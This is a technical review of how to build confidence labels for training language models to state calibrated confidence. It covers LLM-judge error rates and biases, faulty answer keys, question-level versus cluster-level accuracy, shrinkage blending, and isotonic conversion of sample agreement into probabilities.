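A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On mathematics questions, its J was 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, so sharing error rates would do little harm. On biology questions, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. Reusing one model's error rates for the other led to a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. Anyone making confidence labels should therefore measure f and g on answers from the model to be fine-tuned.

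### Why more samples don't help

The formula describes averages over many answers, but a judge's errors on a single question are not independent. Suppose the model gives the same right answer in eight of ten samples and wrong answers in the other two. If the judge marks that right answer wrong once, it will probably do so all eight times, and sampled accuracy will be 0 instead of 0.8. Drawing 1,000 samples would not help, because the judge would probably repeat the error on about 800 of them.

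Suppose a judge with g = 0.10 and no false passes grades ten such questions. Nine get the right label of 0.8 and one gets 0, so the average is 0.72, which matches the formula. Applying the correction to each question would raise the nine correct labels to 0.89 and leave the wrong one at 0. The correction works better on averages over groups of questions, because it fixes the overall shift but doesn't identify which grades were wrong.

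Running the judge again doesn't help much. Feng and colleagues split each grading error into a systematic part, which is the judge's average error over repeated runs, and a fluctuation around it. Averaging more runs shrinks only the fluctuation. In their main test, two runs of a yes/no judge differed by only 0.018 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judge scored right answers 0.198 too low on average. Most of its error must therefore be systematic, and reducing that part takes a different judge or better information about the answer.

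### How reliable judges are

Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether the most common answer to each TriviaQA question matched the reference answer. To support this method, they cite their earlier comparison with human scoring on 336 questions, which found 97% agreement, or about ten disagreements. That is a good result, but overall agreement doesn't determine f and g. If 50 of the 336 answers had been wrong and all ten disagreements had been false passes, f would have been 0.20.

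Other checks on short factual answers also found high agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* reports 98% to 100% agreement, depending on the type of question, between its judge and one annotator who followed the same guidelines. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment* found that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones, using 500 individual facts in all.

Agreement was lower in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where the judge, GPT-4o, graded wordier replies. It agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 replies and with the other on 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 95.7%.

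Some studies report false passes and false fails separately. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The raters marked 72% correct, but the judge passed only 62.1%, partly because it failed answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Its false-pass rate works out to about 3% and its false-fail rate to 15%.

Feng and colleagues ran their main test on 384 answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing. Annotators had checked the answers against the facts. The table below includes four of the graders they tested, including BEM, a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers. For graders that give partial scores, f is the average score of wrong answers, and g is the average amount by which right answers fall short of a full score. The last two columns show the results of the formula above.

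| Grader | f | g | True 0.5 reads as | True 1 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Feng and colleagues) | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| BEM (Feng and colleagues) | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Yes/no judge with references (Feng and colleagues) | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| FactForm (Feng and colleagues) | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Legal judge (*Beyond Case Law*) | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

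Both ordinary judges in the table are much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, so training on their uncorrected labels would make a model underconfident on questions it knows well.

Many researchers don't check their judges. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automated grading, and only 14 of those 61 compared it with human judgment.

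Ilia and Aziz also showed that the quality of the grader can change how confidence measures rank. They ranked seven measures by AUROC, once with human grades and once with automated ones. For Llama 8B on ambiguous questions, the measure that came first with human grades had an average rank of 1.4 with good automated graders and 6.4 with bad ones. Bad grading tended to hurt the most informative measures most, because flipped verdicts can lower a high AUROC much more than one already near chance.

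### Bias towards length and towards related models

Random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, but errors related to the confidence measure can raise or lower it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that answer length can link the two. They compared seven automatic graders with human labels on 450 answers. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, favoured short answers. Some confidence measures do too, because the probability of a text falls with every added token. This shared bias can make such a confidence measure look good.

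Language-model judges were the least affected by answer length and agreed best with people. Length bias could also affect training labels. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, a model trained on its labels would learn to state lower confidence whenever it writes more.

There is less evidence that judges are biased towards their own model family. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both as the judge and as the source of confidence could inflate results, but they didn't measure the effect. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 4 was much worse at separating right from wrong answers when they came from Gemma 3 than when they came from Qwen. Mistral Large, a judge from neither family, showed a similar gap, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, so Gemma 3's answers were probably harder to grade for reasons other than family bias.

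Steyvers and colleagues used one OpenAI model to grade another's answers on TriviaQA, so a bias toward models from the same family could have affected those labels. Their labels for multiple-choice and mathematics questions avoid this problem because they needed no judge.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

A judge that follows the answer key will misgrade answers when the key is wrong. One TriviaQA key that Meyer and colleagues checked lists ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model's answer of eight was correct. If a model answers eight in every sample, its sampled accuracy is 0, and the label trains it to express no confidence in a correct answer. Meyer and colleagues note that a confident correct answer graded as wrong looks exactly like overconfidence.

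Incomplete answer keys are also a problem. Feng and colleagues took the answers for their main test from EVOUNA, a dataset whose correctness labels were based on reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually right, but only about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong.

They also tested how grading errors affect confidence. They used exact-match grades on a separate set of questions to fit and select rules for adjusting two models' stated confidence. The adjustment improved the Brier score by 0.239 when judged by exact match but worsened it by 0.103 when judged by human grades. In a system that showed only answers with at least 80% confidence, it would have hidden 57 more right answers per 100 and only eight more wrong ones. When they repeated the test with new questions, the harm fell to 0.017 Brier points, and the confidence interval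 included zero. The grading errors came from missed paraphrases as well as faulty answer keys.

To handle gaps in the answer key, FactForm accepts answers that match the reference and looks for evidence on those that don't. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. Because the searches don't depend on the answer, a plausible wrong answer can't bias the evidence in its favour. FactForm uses the same note for every answer to a question, which limits the extra computation when there are many samples to grade. Compared with the yes/no judge, FactForm cut the false-fail rate from 0.198 to 0.082 but raised the false-pass rate from 0.027 to 0.073.

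### Grading without a reference

Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on retrieved evidence or its own knowledge. FactForm uses the judge's knowledge only when an answer differs from the reference and the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. In that case, an answer the judge considers correct gets only 0.75, and one it is unsure about gets 0.5.

The main danger is that the judge shares the model's misconception. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the judge then marks every sample correct and the label becomes 100%, the same as the uncorrected agreement score. A judge from another model family reduces this risk, since Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model seldom repeated a Qwen model's consistent errors. Hand-graded answers are still needed to estimate f and g.

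## Choosing the level at which accuracy is measured

Researchers grade each answer right or wrong, then average the grades over a set of answers to get a percentage. The set might be all answers to one type of question, the answers to a cluster of similar questions, repeated answers to a single question, or just one answer. A wide set needs only one answer per question, but it gives easy and hard questions the same label. A narrow set separates them but requires more samples or makes the labels noisier. Two methods from 2022 used types of question and single questions, and a method from 2024 used clusters. Most newer methods are meant to fit the label to the particular answer in the training example.

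### One label per type of question

Lin and colleagues wrote a test suite called CalibratedMath, in which a program generates 21 kinds of arithmetic question. They split each kind into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. For training they used the kinds based on addition and subtraction, which have just over a hundred sub-tasks. From each sub-task T they drew 100 questions, took GPT-3's answer to each, and computed the share of right answers, p̂_T. All 100 questions then got the same label:

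label = ⌊100 · p̂_T⌋ %

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 questions right, all 100 examples get the label "61%", including the 39 with wrong answers.

With 100 questions, the standard error of p̂_T is at most 5 percentage points, so the label describes the sub-task well, but it can still be badly wrong for a single question. Lin and colleagues give the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which might get a low-confidence label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. Similarly, in one of their printed prompts, the correct rounding of 57,368 to 57,400 has a confidence of 19%.

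The fine-tuned model was tested on two sets of unfamiliar questions. "Multi-answer" questions have several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", and GPT-3 finds them fairly easy. Its median accuracy per sub-task was 65% on these, compared with 21% on the training questions. "Multiply-divide" questions are harder than the training questions. The table below gives the results in percent; lower values are better. The calibration error is like ECE, but its bins hold equal numbers of answers.

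| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, trained on sub-task labels | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the word "True", trained on right-or-wrong outcomes | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave its own answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
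| The same confidence every time, fitted to the training set | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Written confidence did far better than the alternatives on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, its Brier score was no better than a constant's, and its calibration error was the worst of the four. The first two rows also compare the coarsest labels with the finest, since the "True" version was trained on whether each answer was correct. Neither level gave better results on both sets. Lin and colleagues suspect that the "True" version did badly on Multi-answer because their setup made overfitting harder to avoid.

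Training on labels averaged over a sub-task can make a model's written confidence in individual answers less accurate. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right, so both are labelled 50%. A model that gives 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but training on the labels would push both numbers towards 50%. Lin and colleagues found that, past a certain point, the model kept getting closer to the labels in their training data while its Brier score on individual answers stopped improving or got worse. They therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples.

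A model could match sub-task labels just by counting digits and recognising the operation. Lin and colleagues checked for this by training a simple statistical model on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in five levels. The simple model's Brier score was much worse on Multiply-divide (17.7 against 12.7) but only slightly worse on Multi-answer (29.7 against 29.0). GPT-3 had probably learned something beyond these surface features, though the evidence from Multi-answer is weak.

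### One label per cluster of similar questions

Most question sets don't come sorted into sub-tasks. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, replaced the missing categories with automatic clusters. Their method, APRICOT, has four steps:

1. Ask the language model each question once and grade the answer.
2. Compute an embedding of each question, as *SaySelf* does for replies.
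3. Group nearby questions with a clustering algorithm that needs no preset number of clusters.
4. Give every question in a cluster the cluster's accuracy as its label.

Ulmer and colleagues trained a separate small model to predict these labels from the question and the answer, and left the language model unchanged. The labels could be used equally well to fine-tune a language model to state its confidence.

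The minimum cluster size was three, and most clusters had exactly three questions. The labels for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter open model, were therefore concentrated around 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. In a cluster of three, an answer's own correctness makes up a third of its label, so the label is still partly answer-level. Right answers get at least 0.33, and wrong answers get at most 0.67.

The clusters varied in quality. One TriviaQA cluster has three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint or part of one, and a model that knows one answer can probably work out the others. Another has questions about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, IBM's Deep Blue and an Apple handheld, which have little in common except that they are all computers. In CoQA, where each question refers to a passage of text, one cluster is almost all variants of "Who was killed?". These questions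 presumably belong to different passages, so they could vary a lot in difficulty.

Ulmer and colleagues compared cluster labels with plain right-or-wrong labels. Each cell below gives the result for right-or-wrong labels first and cluster labels second.

| Language model and question set | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
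| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.04 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 0.65 → 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.19 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.81 → 0.81 |

Cluster labels clearly improved calibration, but discrimination hardly changed in three of the four cases. Some of the gain in ECE may have nothing to do with clusters, because the training on right-or-wrong labels used a weighting that distorts calibration by itself. It gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, as if the language model were right half the time, but GPT-3.5 was right on 85% of the TriviaQA questions.

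### One label per question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured accuracy separately for each question. They wanted a model to predict, before it answers, the probability that it knows the answer, which they call P(IK), for "I know". For each question they drew 30 samples at a temperature of 1 and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 copies marked "I don't know".

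The copies are a convenient way to enter a percentage. If the model predicts a probability q of knowing the answer, its total loss on the 30 copies is

−20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 2/3, the sampled accuracy. The method works because the model's prediction is a probability, which Kadavath and colleagues read from an extra output added to the network. Written confidence can't be trained this way, because copies labelled "100%" and "0%" contain no intermediate numbers to learn. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped it.

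The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions after training on TriviaQA alone. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the same model reached only 0.606, and its confidence was far too low. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training set raised its LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853.

A model trained on question-level labels may also just learn which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it can answer. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on different text, then looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only model A could answer.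 Each model had learned something about which questions it could answer itself, but a gap of about six points suggests that most of what it had learned was general difficulty.

### When a question's own samples beat the group's accuracy

Group labels and question labels both estimate the question's unknown true accuracy, p. Comparing their squared errors shows which is closer to p. A label's squared error is also the amount it adds to the expected Brier score of a model that states that label as its confidence on freshly sampled answers.

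If the model's true accuracy on a question is p, a label based on N samples of that question has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. A group label gives every question in the group the same value. If the true accuracies in the group have mean m and variance v, and the group is large enough to measure m almost exactly, the label's average squared error is about v.

To compare the two, the question label's error has to be averaged over the group as well. The average of p² is m² + v, so the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − v, and the question label's average error is

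(m(1 − m) − v) / N

This is smaller than v when

N > m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose a group of questions has a mean accuracy of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, which means that the questions' true accuracies typically differ from the mean by about 0.22. The two kinds of label are equally good at the threshold of 0.25/0.05 − 1 = 4 samples per question. With ten samples, the question label has an error of 0.02, while the group label's error is still 0.05.

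The threshold depends heavily on how similar in difficulty the questions in the group are. With v = 0.01, the question label needs more than 24 samples to be better than the group label. Some models, like Gemma 3 4B in Cacioli's study, give samples that are mostly all right or all wrong on a given question. If about half of such a model's answers were right overall, v would be around 0.2 and the threshold would be below one, so even a single sample would give a better label than the overall accuracy. A group label is only competitive if the grouping already explains most of the differences in difficulty.

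The formula also shows that Lin and colleagues gained no precision by using groups. Greedy answers don't vary, so each question's accuracy is exactly 0 or 1 and a single answer measures it without error. The groups only turned outcomes into percentages.

Small clusters have sampling error too. If a label is the accuracy over K questions with one answer each, including the question itself, its average squared error is

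m(1 − m)/K + v(1 − 2/K)

For K = 3, m = 0.5 and v = 0.05, the error is 0.10, twice that of a large group with the same variance. A good cluster should have a lower variance than a large group, but even with v = 0 the error would be 0.083. Asking three equally hard questions once each gives the same precision as asking one of them three times, so at best a three-question cluster matches the precision of three samples per question with a third of the sampling.

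### Blending the two estimates

A researcher who has both estimates doesn't need to choose between them. A weighted average, known as a shrinkage estimate because it pulls each question's accuracy towards the group mean, has a smaller error than either:

label = w · p̂ + (1 − w) · m, with w = N / (N + N₀) and N₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Here p̂ is the question's sampled accuracy, and N₀ is the same threshold as before. The formula amounts to adding N₀ imaginary samples that are right at the group's average rate. With m = 0.5 and v = 0.05, N₀ is 4, so a question with three right answers in ten gets (3 + 4 × 0.5)/14, or 0.36. Ten right answers would give 0.86, and none would give 0.14.

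Blending also mostly corrects the label for 10 × 10. Suppose GPT-3 gets 20% of two-digit multiplications right, with a variance of 0.05 between questions, but answers 10 × 10 correctly in all ten samples. Then N₀ is 2.2, and the label is (10 + 2.2 × 0.2)/12.2, or 86%, instead of the group label of 20%.

The table below compares the labels for m = 0.5 and v = 0.05.

| Label | Answers per question | Average squared error |
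|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over 3 questions | 1 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy over 100 questions | 1 | 0.052 |
| The question's own accuracy | 1 | 0.200 |
| The question's own accuracy | 4 | 0.050 |
| The question's own accuracy | 10 | 0.020 |
| The question's own accuracy | 30 | 0.007 |
| Blend with the accuracy of a large group | 4 | 0.025 |
| Blend with the accuracy of a large group | 10 | 0.014 |

The researcher has to estimate the variance v from the data. Measured accuracies vary more than the true ones because they include sampling noise, so the researcher computes the variance of the measured accuracies and subtracts the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1). If ten samples per question give a measured variance of 0.07 and the average to subtract is 0.02, then v is 0.05. Skipping the subtraction would make v too large and the blend too weak.

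The same mathematics appears in work on reinforcement learning, where a training program estimates the average reward for each prompt from a few attempts. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) derives a blend of the prompt's own average and the average over all prompts, and shows that the best blend has a smaller error than either average alone. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) reaches the same rule, which gives more weight to the overall average when there are few attempts per prompt or the prompts are alike. Neither paper tests confidence labels, so the case for blending them rests on the derivation. The benefit may also be small in practice, because training on thousands of noisy labels already averages out some of the noise.

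### Accuracy on the question and confidence in the answer

Even a perfect measurement of p can be the wrong label for a training example, because p is the chance that a fresh sample is right, while the example contains one particular answer.

The two flawed questions in the CogConf example both had a sampled accuracy of 40%, but the most common answer was right only on the one with scattered errors. A researcher who puts the most common answer into the training example would give the same 40% label to a right answer and a wrong one.

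If scattered errors are the more common kind, such labels make the model underconfident. Suppose the most common answer is right on 75% of the questions where sampled accuracy is 40%. The calibrated label for those answers is 75%, and stating 40% instead adds (0.75 − 0.40)², or about 0.12, to the Brier score. That is six times the sampling error of ten samples in the example above, and drawing more samples would reduce only the sampling error.

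Sampled accuracy does fit if the researcher picks one of the samples at random. Over many such examples, 40% of the answers labelled 40% will be right. But right and wrong answers to the same question still get the same label, which limits discrimination. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and always states that accuracy as its confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.80, because a fifth of its wrong answers have 80% confidence and a fifth of its right answers have 20%.

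Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example in which question-level accuracy is a poor measure of what a model knows. Asked to name a composite integer (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) from 1 to 100, a model that picks numbers at random is right about 75% of the time. A label of 75% is reasonable before the model answers. After it answers, the label is too low if the answer is 60, which is obviously composite, and too high if the answer is 97, which is prime.

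The right level therefore depends on where the confidence appears in the reply. A question-level label suits a model that states its confidence before it answers, as in P(IK). If the model states its confidence after answering, it can take the answer into account, so the label should depend on that answer.

Some evidence suggests that models have answer-specific information at that point. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a model's internal activations at the line break right after its answer. Activations at the most informative layer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. Ulmer and colleagues also found that their small model predicted correctness better when given the answer as well as the question, although the question alone gave respectable results.

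*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced wrong answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before it stated its confidence. Its confidence shifted by similar amounts whether the replacement was the true answer or another plausible wrong one. Without training, this model's confidence seems to depend on which answer it has committed to and hardly at all on whether that answer is true.

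Newer methods account for the particular answer in different ways. Steyvers and colleagues write the most common answer into the example and use the accuracy of all such answers with the same agreement score. Wang and colleagues average the question's sampled accuracy with the verdict on the particular answer. In ConfTuner, Li and colleagues take the probabilities that the model gives to each possible confidence number and score them against the single verdict on its answer, using a version of the Brier score as the loss. If answers of some kind are right two-thirds of the time, the loss favours writing "67%", although no training example contains that number. The averaging happens during training, over all the answers that the model treats alike, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

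### What models learn from exact question-level labels

Better labels help only if the model can learn to predict them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), using labels with no sampling error. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. The label was the exact probability of the correct option, which sampled accuracy would approach with unlimited samples.

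They trained each model to predict this number before answering. As in Kadavath and colleagues' work, the prediction came from an extra output rather than from written text. The questions covered general academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and simple arithmetic. Whole categories, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication, appeared only in the test.

Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the extra output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of that gain may come from the switch from written text to an extra output rather than from the training, since the comparison changes both.

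Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. It serves the same purpose as the agreement score but can be computed without sampling.

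The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, illustrate the general pattern:

| Test questions | Correlation of predicted accuracy with true accuracy | Correlation of predicted accuracy with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, unfamiliar specialties | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, easy multiplication | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was confident whenever it strongly favoured one option, even in the many cases where that option was wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although its true accuracy was close to zero on many questions. Questions that the model reliably got wrong had labels near 0, so the labels contained the information needed to catch these errors, but the model did not learn to recognise such errors in specialties it hadn't trained on.

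The arithmetic results differed because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The training set included easy addition and harder multiplication, so easy multiplication was not really new. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the distance to the nearest training questions grew.

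The order of learning is consistent with this. On the academic and medical sets, predictions matched consistency early in training. With more training, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular material, and this carried over only to similar material.

The study is limited because the models were small and compressed, they answered without reasoning first, and correlation doesn't measure calibration. A prediction based on consistency can be well calibrated on average and still be far too high on every repeated error. The predictions also came before the answer, so the study doesn't rule out that models would learn more from answer-level labels.

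The results suggest that accuracy per question is most useful on topics close to those that users will ask about. A training set probably needs graded questions about ophthalmology, or something close to it, to lower a model's confidence in its repeated errors on that subject. On distant topics, the models' confidence mostly depended on how strongly they favoured one answer. Labels based on agreement might teach them nearly as much there, provided that the labels match how often such answers are right.

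## Converting agreement into a probability of being right

The factual calibration step replaces each agreement score with the accuracy that researchers observe at that score on questions with known answers, because an answer that appears in eight of ten samples isn't necessarily right 80% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues use a lookup table for this, while *Uncertainty Distillation*, by Hager, Mueller and colleagues, fits a curve. A workshop paper, *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, reported preliminary experiments with the same idea on a smaller model.

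### The lookup table

To build the table, Steyvers and colleagues sort questions by agreement score s and find how often the most common answer is right at each score:

a(s) = (questions with score s whose most common answer is right) / (questions with score s)

The label is a(s) plus a small random amount. The table below uses invented results for 540 questions with ten samples each. The next part explains its last column.

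| Agreement score | Questions | Most common answer right | Lookup value a(s) | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The raw agreement scores in this example are overconfident at every level and have an ECE of 0.29. A question with a score of 0.8 would get a label of about 32%.

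Once the table exists, the researcher can label a new question from its agreement score alone, even if the question has no answer key. A hundred graded questions per score are enough for a reasonably precise table.

The conversion also corrects the upward bias of the modal share, because the scores used to build the table have the same bias. This only works if the new scores come from the same number of samples, temperature and rule for grouping answers.

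### Isotonic regression

In the example, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.28 as agreement rises from 0.6 to 0.7. With only 50 questions at each score, a difference of this size can easily be chance. Isotonic regression smooths out such dips by fitting the closest curve that never goes down. If answer i has score fᵢ and outcome zᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it looks for the function c that minimizes

Σᵢ (zᵢ − c(fᵢ))², where c(f) never decreases as f increases

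For a small table, this can be done by hand:

1. Go up the table until accuracy falls. The first fall is from 0.40 to 0.28.
2. Merge the two rows and compute their joint accuracy, (20 + 14)/(50 + 50) = 0.34.
3. Compare this with the next row. Since 0.32 is still lower than 0.34, merge again: (34 + 32)/(100 + 100) = 0.33.
4. Check the neighbours. The row below has 0.15 and the row above has 0.55, so the values now rise throughout and the procedure ends.

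Isotonic regression minimizes the Brier score times the number of answers, so it finds the map with the best Brier score on these answers among all maps that never decrease. Without that restriction, the best map would be the lookup table, so the two methods differ only where observed accuracy falls as agreement rises.

The restriction matters more when there are many possible scores. Ten samples give at most ten agreement scores, and a dataset of several thousand questions usually has plenty of examples of each. Hager and colleagues draw 100 or 1,000 samples, so some scores may occur only a few times, and a plain lookup would give those scores very noisy labels.

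In the lookup table, a score of 0.3 covers only questions whose most common answer appeared in three of ten samples. Hager and colleagues record every distinct answer, so a share of 0.3 in their map includes both most common answers and answers that came second to a more popular one. The accuracies can differ, so a map made for one kind of score shouldn't be used for the other.

### What conversion did for calibration

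Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-PRO (2,000 training questions), GSM8K (2,000) and TriviaQA (800), separately and together. To isolate the effect of the factual calibration step, they also trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement scores. The table gives each model's ECE on new questions from the set it was trained on.

| Question set | Before fine-tuning | Raw agreement scores themselves | After training on raw scores | After training on converted scores |
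|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Training on raw agreement labels removed about half of the original calibration error. On MMLU-PRO and GSM8K, the remaining error was close to that of the labels themselves, which suggests that the model had learned to copy their overconfidence. Converting agreement into a probability of being right cut ECE by a further 0.27 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.28) across all comparisons, including models trained on the three sets together.

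Conversion made no clear difference to discrimination, changing AUROC by −0.01 (interval −0.03 to 0.01). Fine-tuning with converted labels did improve discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-PRO and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, with an even larger gain on GSM8K. Models trained on raw scores did about as well, so the improvement must come mostly from the agreement scores and not from the answer key.

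Accuracy stayed about the same, as expected, since the target answer is the model's own most common answer. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.11, although its AUROC on TriviaQA barely changed (0.73 to 0.74).

Conversion helps more when the raw scores are more overconfident. The test questions overrepresented cases where the samples disagreed. On the full TriviaQA data, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement scores had an ECE of only 0.08 and Llama's had an ECE of 0.04, so conversion can't improve them much. On the full MMLU-PRO data, the ECEs were 0.29 and 0.16, so conversion would still have been worthwhile for both models.

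### Results from Uncertainty Distillation

Hager and colleagues tested two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, on MMLU and SocialIQA. For each dataset, they fitted the isotonic map to sampled answers to 20,000 questions. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers, each labelled with one of five confidence levels based on the converted values. The table compares the AUROC of the fine-tuned models' confidence with the AUROC from measuring agreement among 20 samples at the time of use and from prompting the original model for its confidence.

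| Model and question set | Uncertainty Distillation | Agreement among 20 samples | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.548 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.545 |

The fine-tuned models did best in all four cases, but they were 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the prompted models. The largest loss was for Llama-3B on MMLU, where the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 53.2% and the prompted model's was 61.3%.

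Hager and colleagues plotted accuracy at each confidence level and found that it generally rose with stated confidence. They didn't report ECE, because phrases such as "high confidence" have no obvious numerical value, so their results can't be compared directly with the ECE figures from Steyvers and colleagues.

They did measure AUROC with and without the conversion step:

| Model and question set | With conversion | Without conversion |
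|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.680 |
| T5-base, SQuAD | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| Instruct-T5, 15 short-answer tasks | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| FLAN-T5, the same 15 tasks | 0.873 | 0.883 |

T5-base and Instruct-T5 are small models whose answer shares already matched their accuracy well, so the map hardly changed their labels. FLAN-T5 is a special case because it had been trained on the calibration questions before the experiment. The large gain for Llama-3B is harder to explain.

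### Why an order-preserving map can change the ranking

A map that keeps the order of the confidence values exactly can't change AUROC. Platt scaling is one such map. It uses two fitted numbers, a and b:

ĉ = σ(a · ln(c/(1 − c)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The map is increasing when a is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted the map to 22 combinations of model and task, and a was positive every time, so the map never changed the ranking.

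Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the example. It therefore changes AUROC, while Platt scaling doesn't, according to Lightrun's *Isotonic calibration changes rank-based test metrics values*, a reposted bug report about scikit-learn, the software library that Hager and colleagues used. But the effect is usually small. In the example, ties move the AUROC of the labels only from 0.773 to 0.776.

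The gain more likely comes from sorting the scores into five levels. Suppose the levels are five equal ranges from 0 to 1, with boundary values going to the higher level. Without conversion, the 400 example questions with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 all get "very high confidence", although their accuracies are 32%, 55% and 85%. With conversion, these three groups get "low", "medium" and "very high". The AUROC of the labels is 0.64 without conversion and 0.78 with it. Conversion adds no information about individual questions, but it reduces how much is lost when the scores are sorted into levels.

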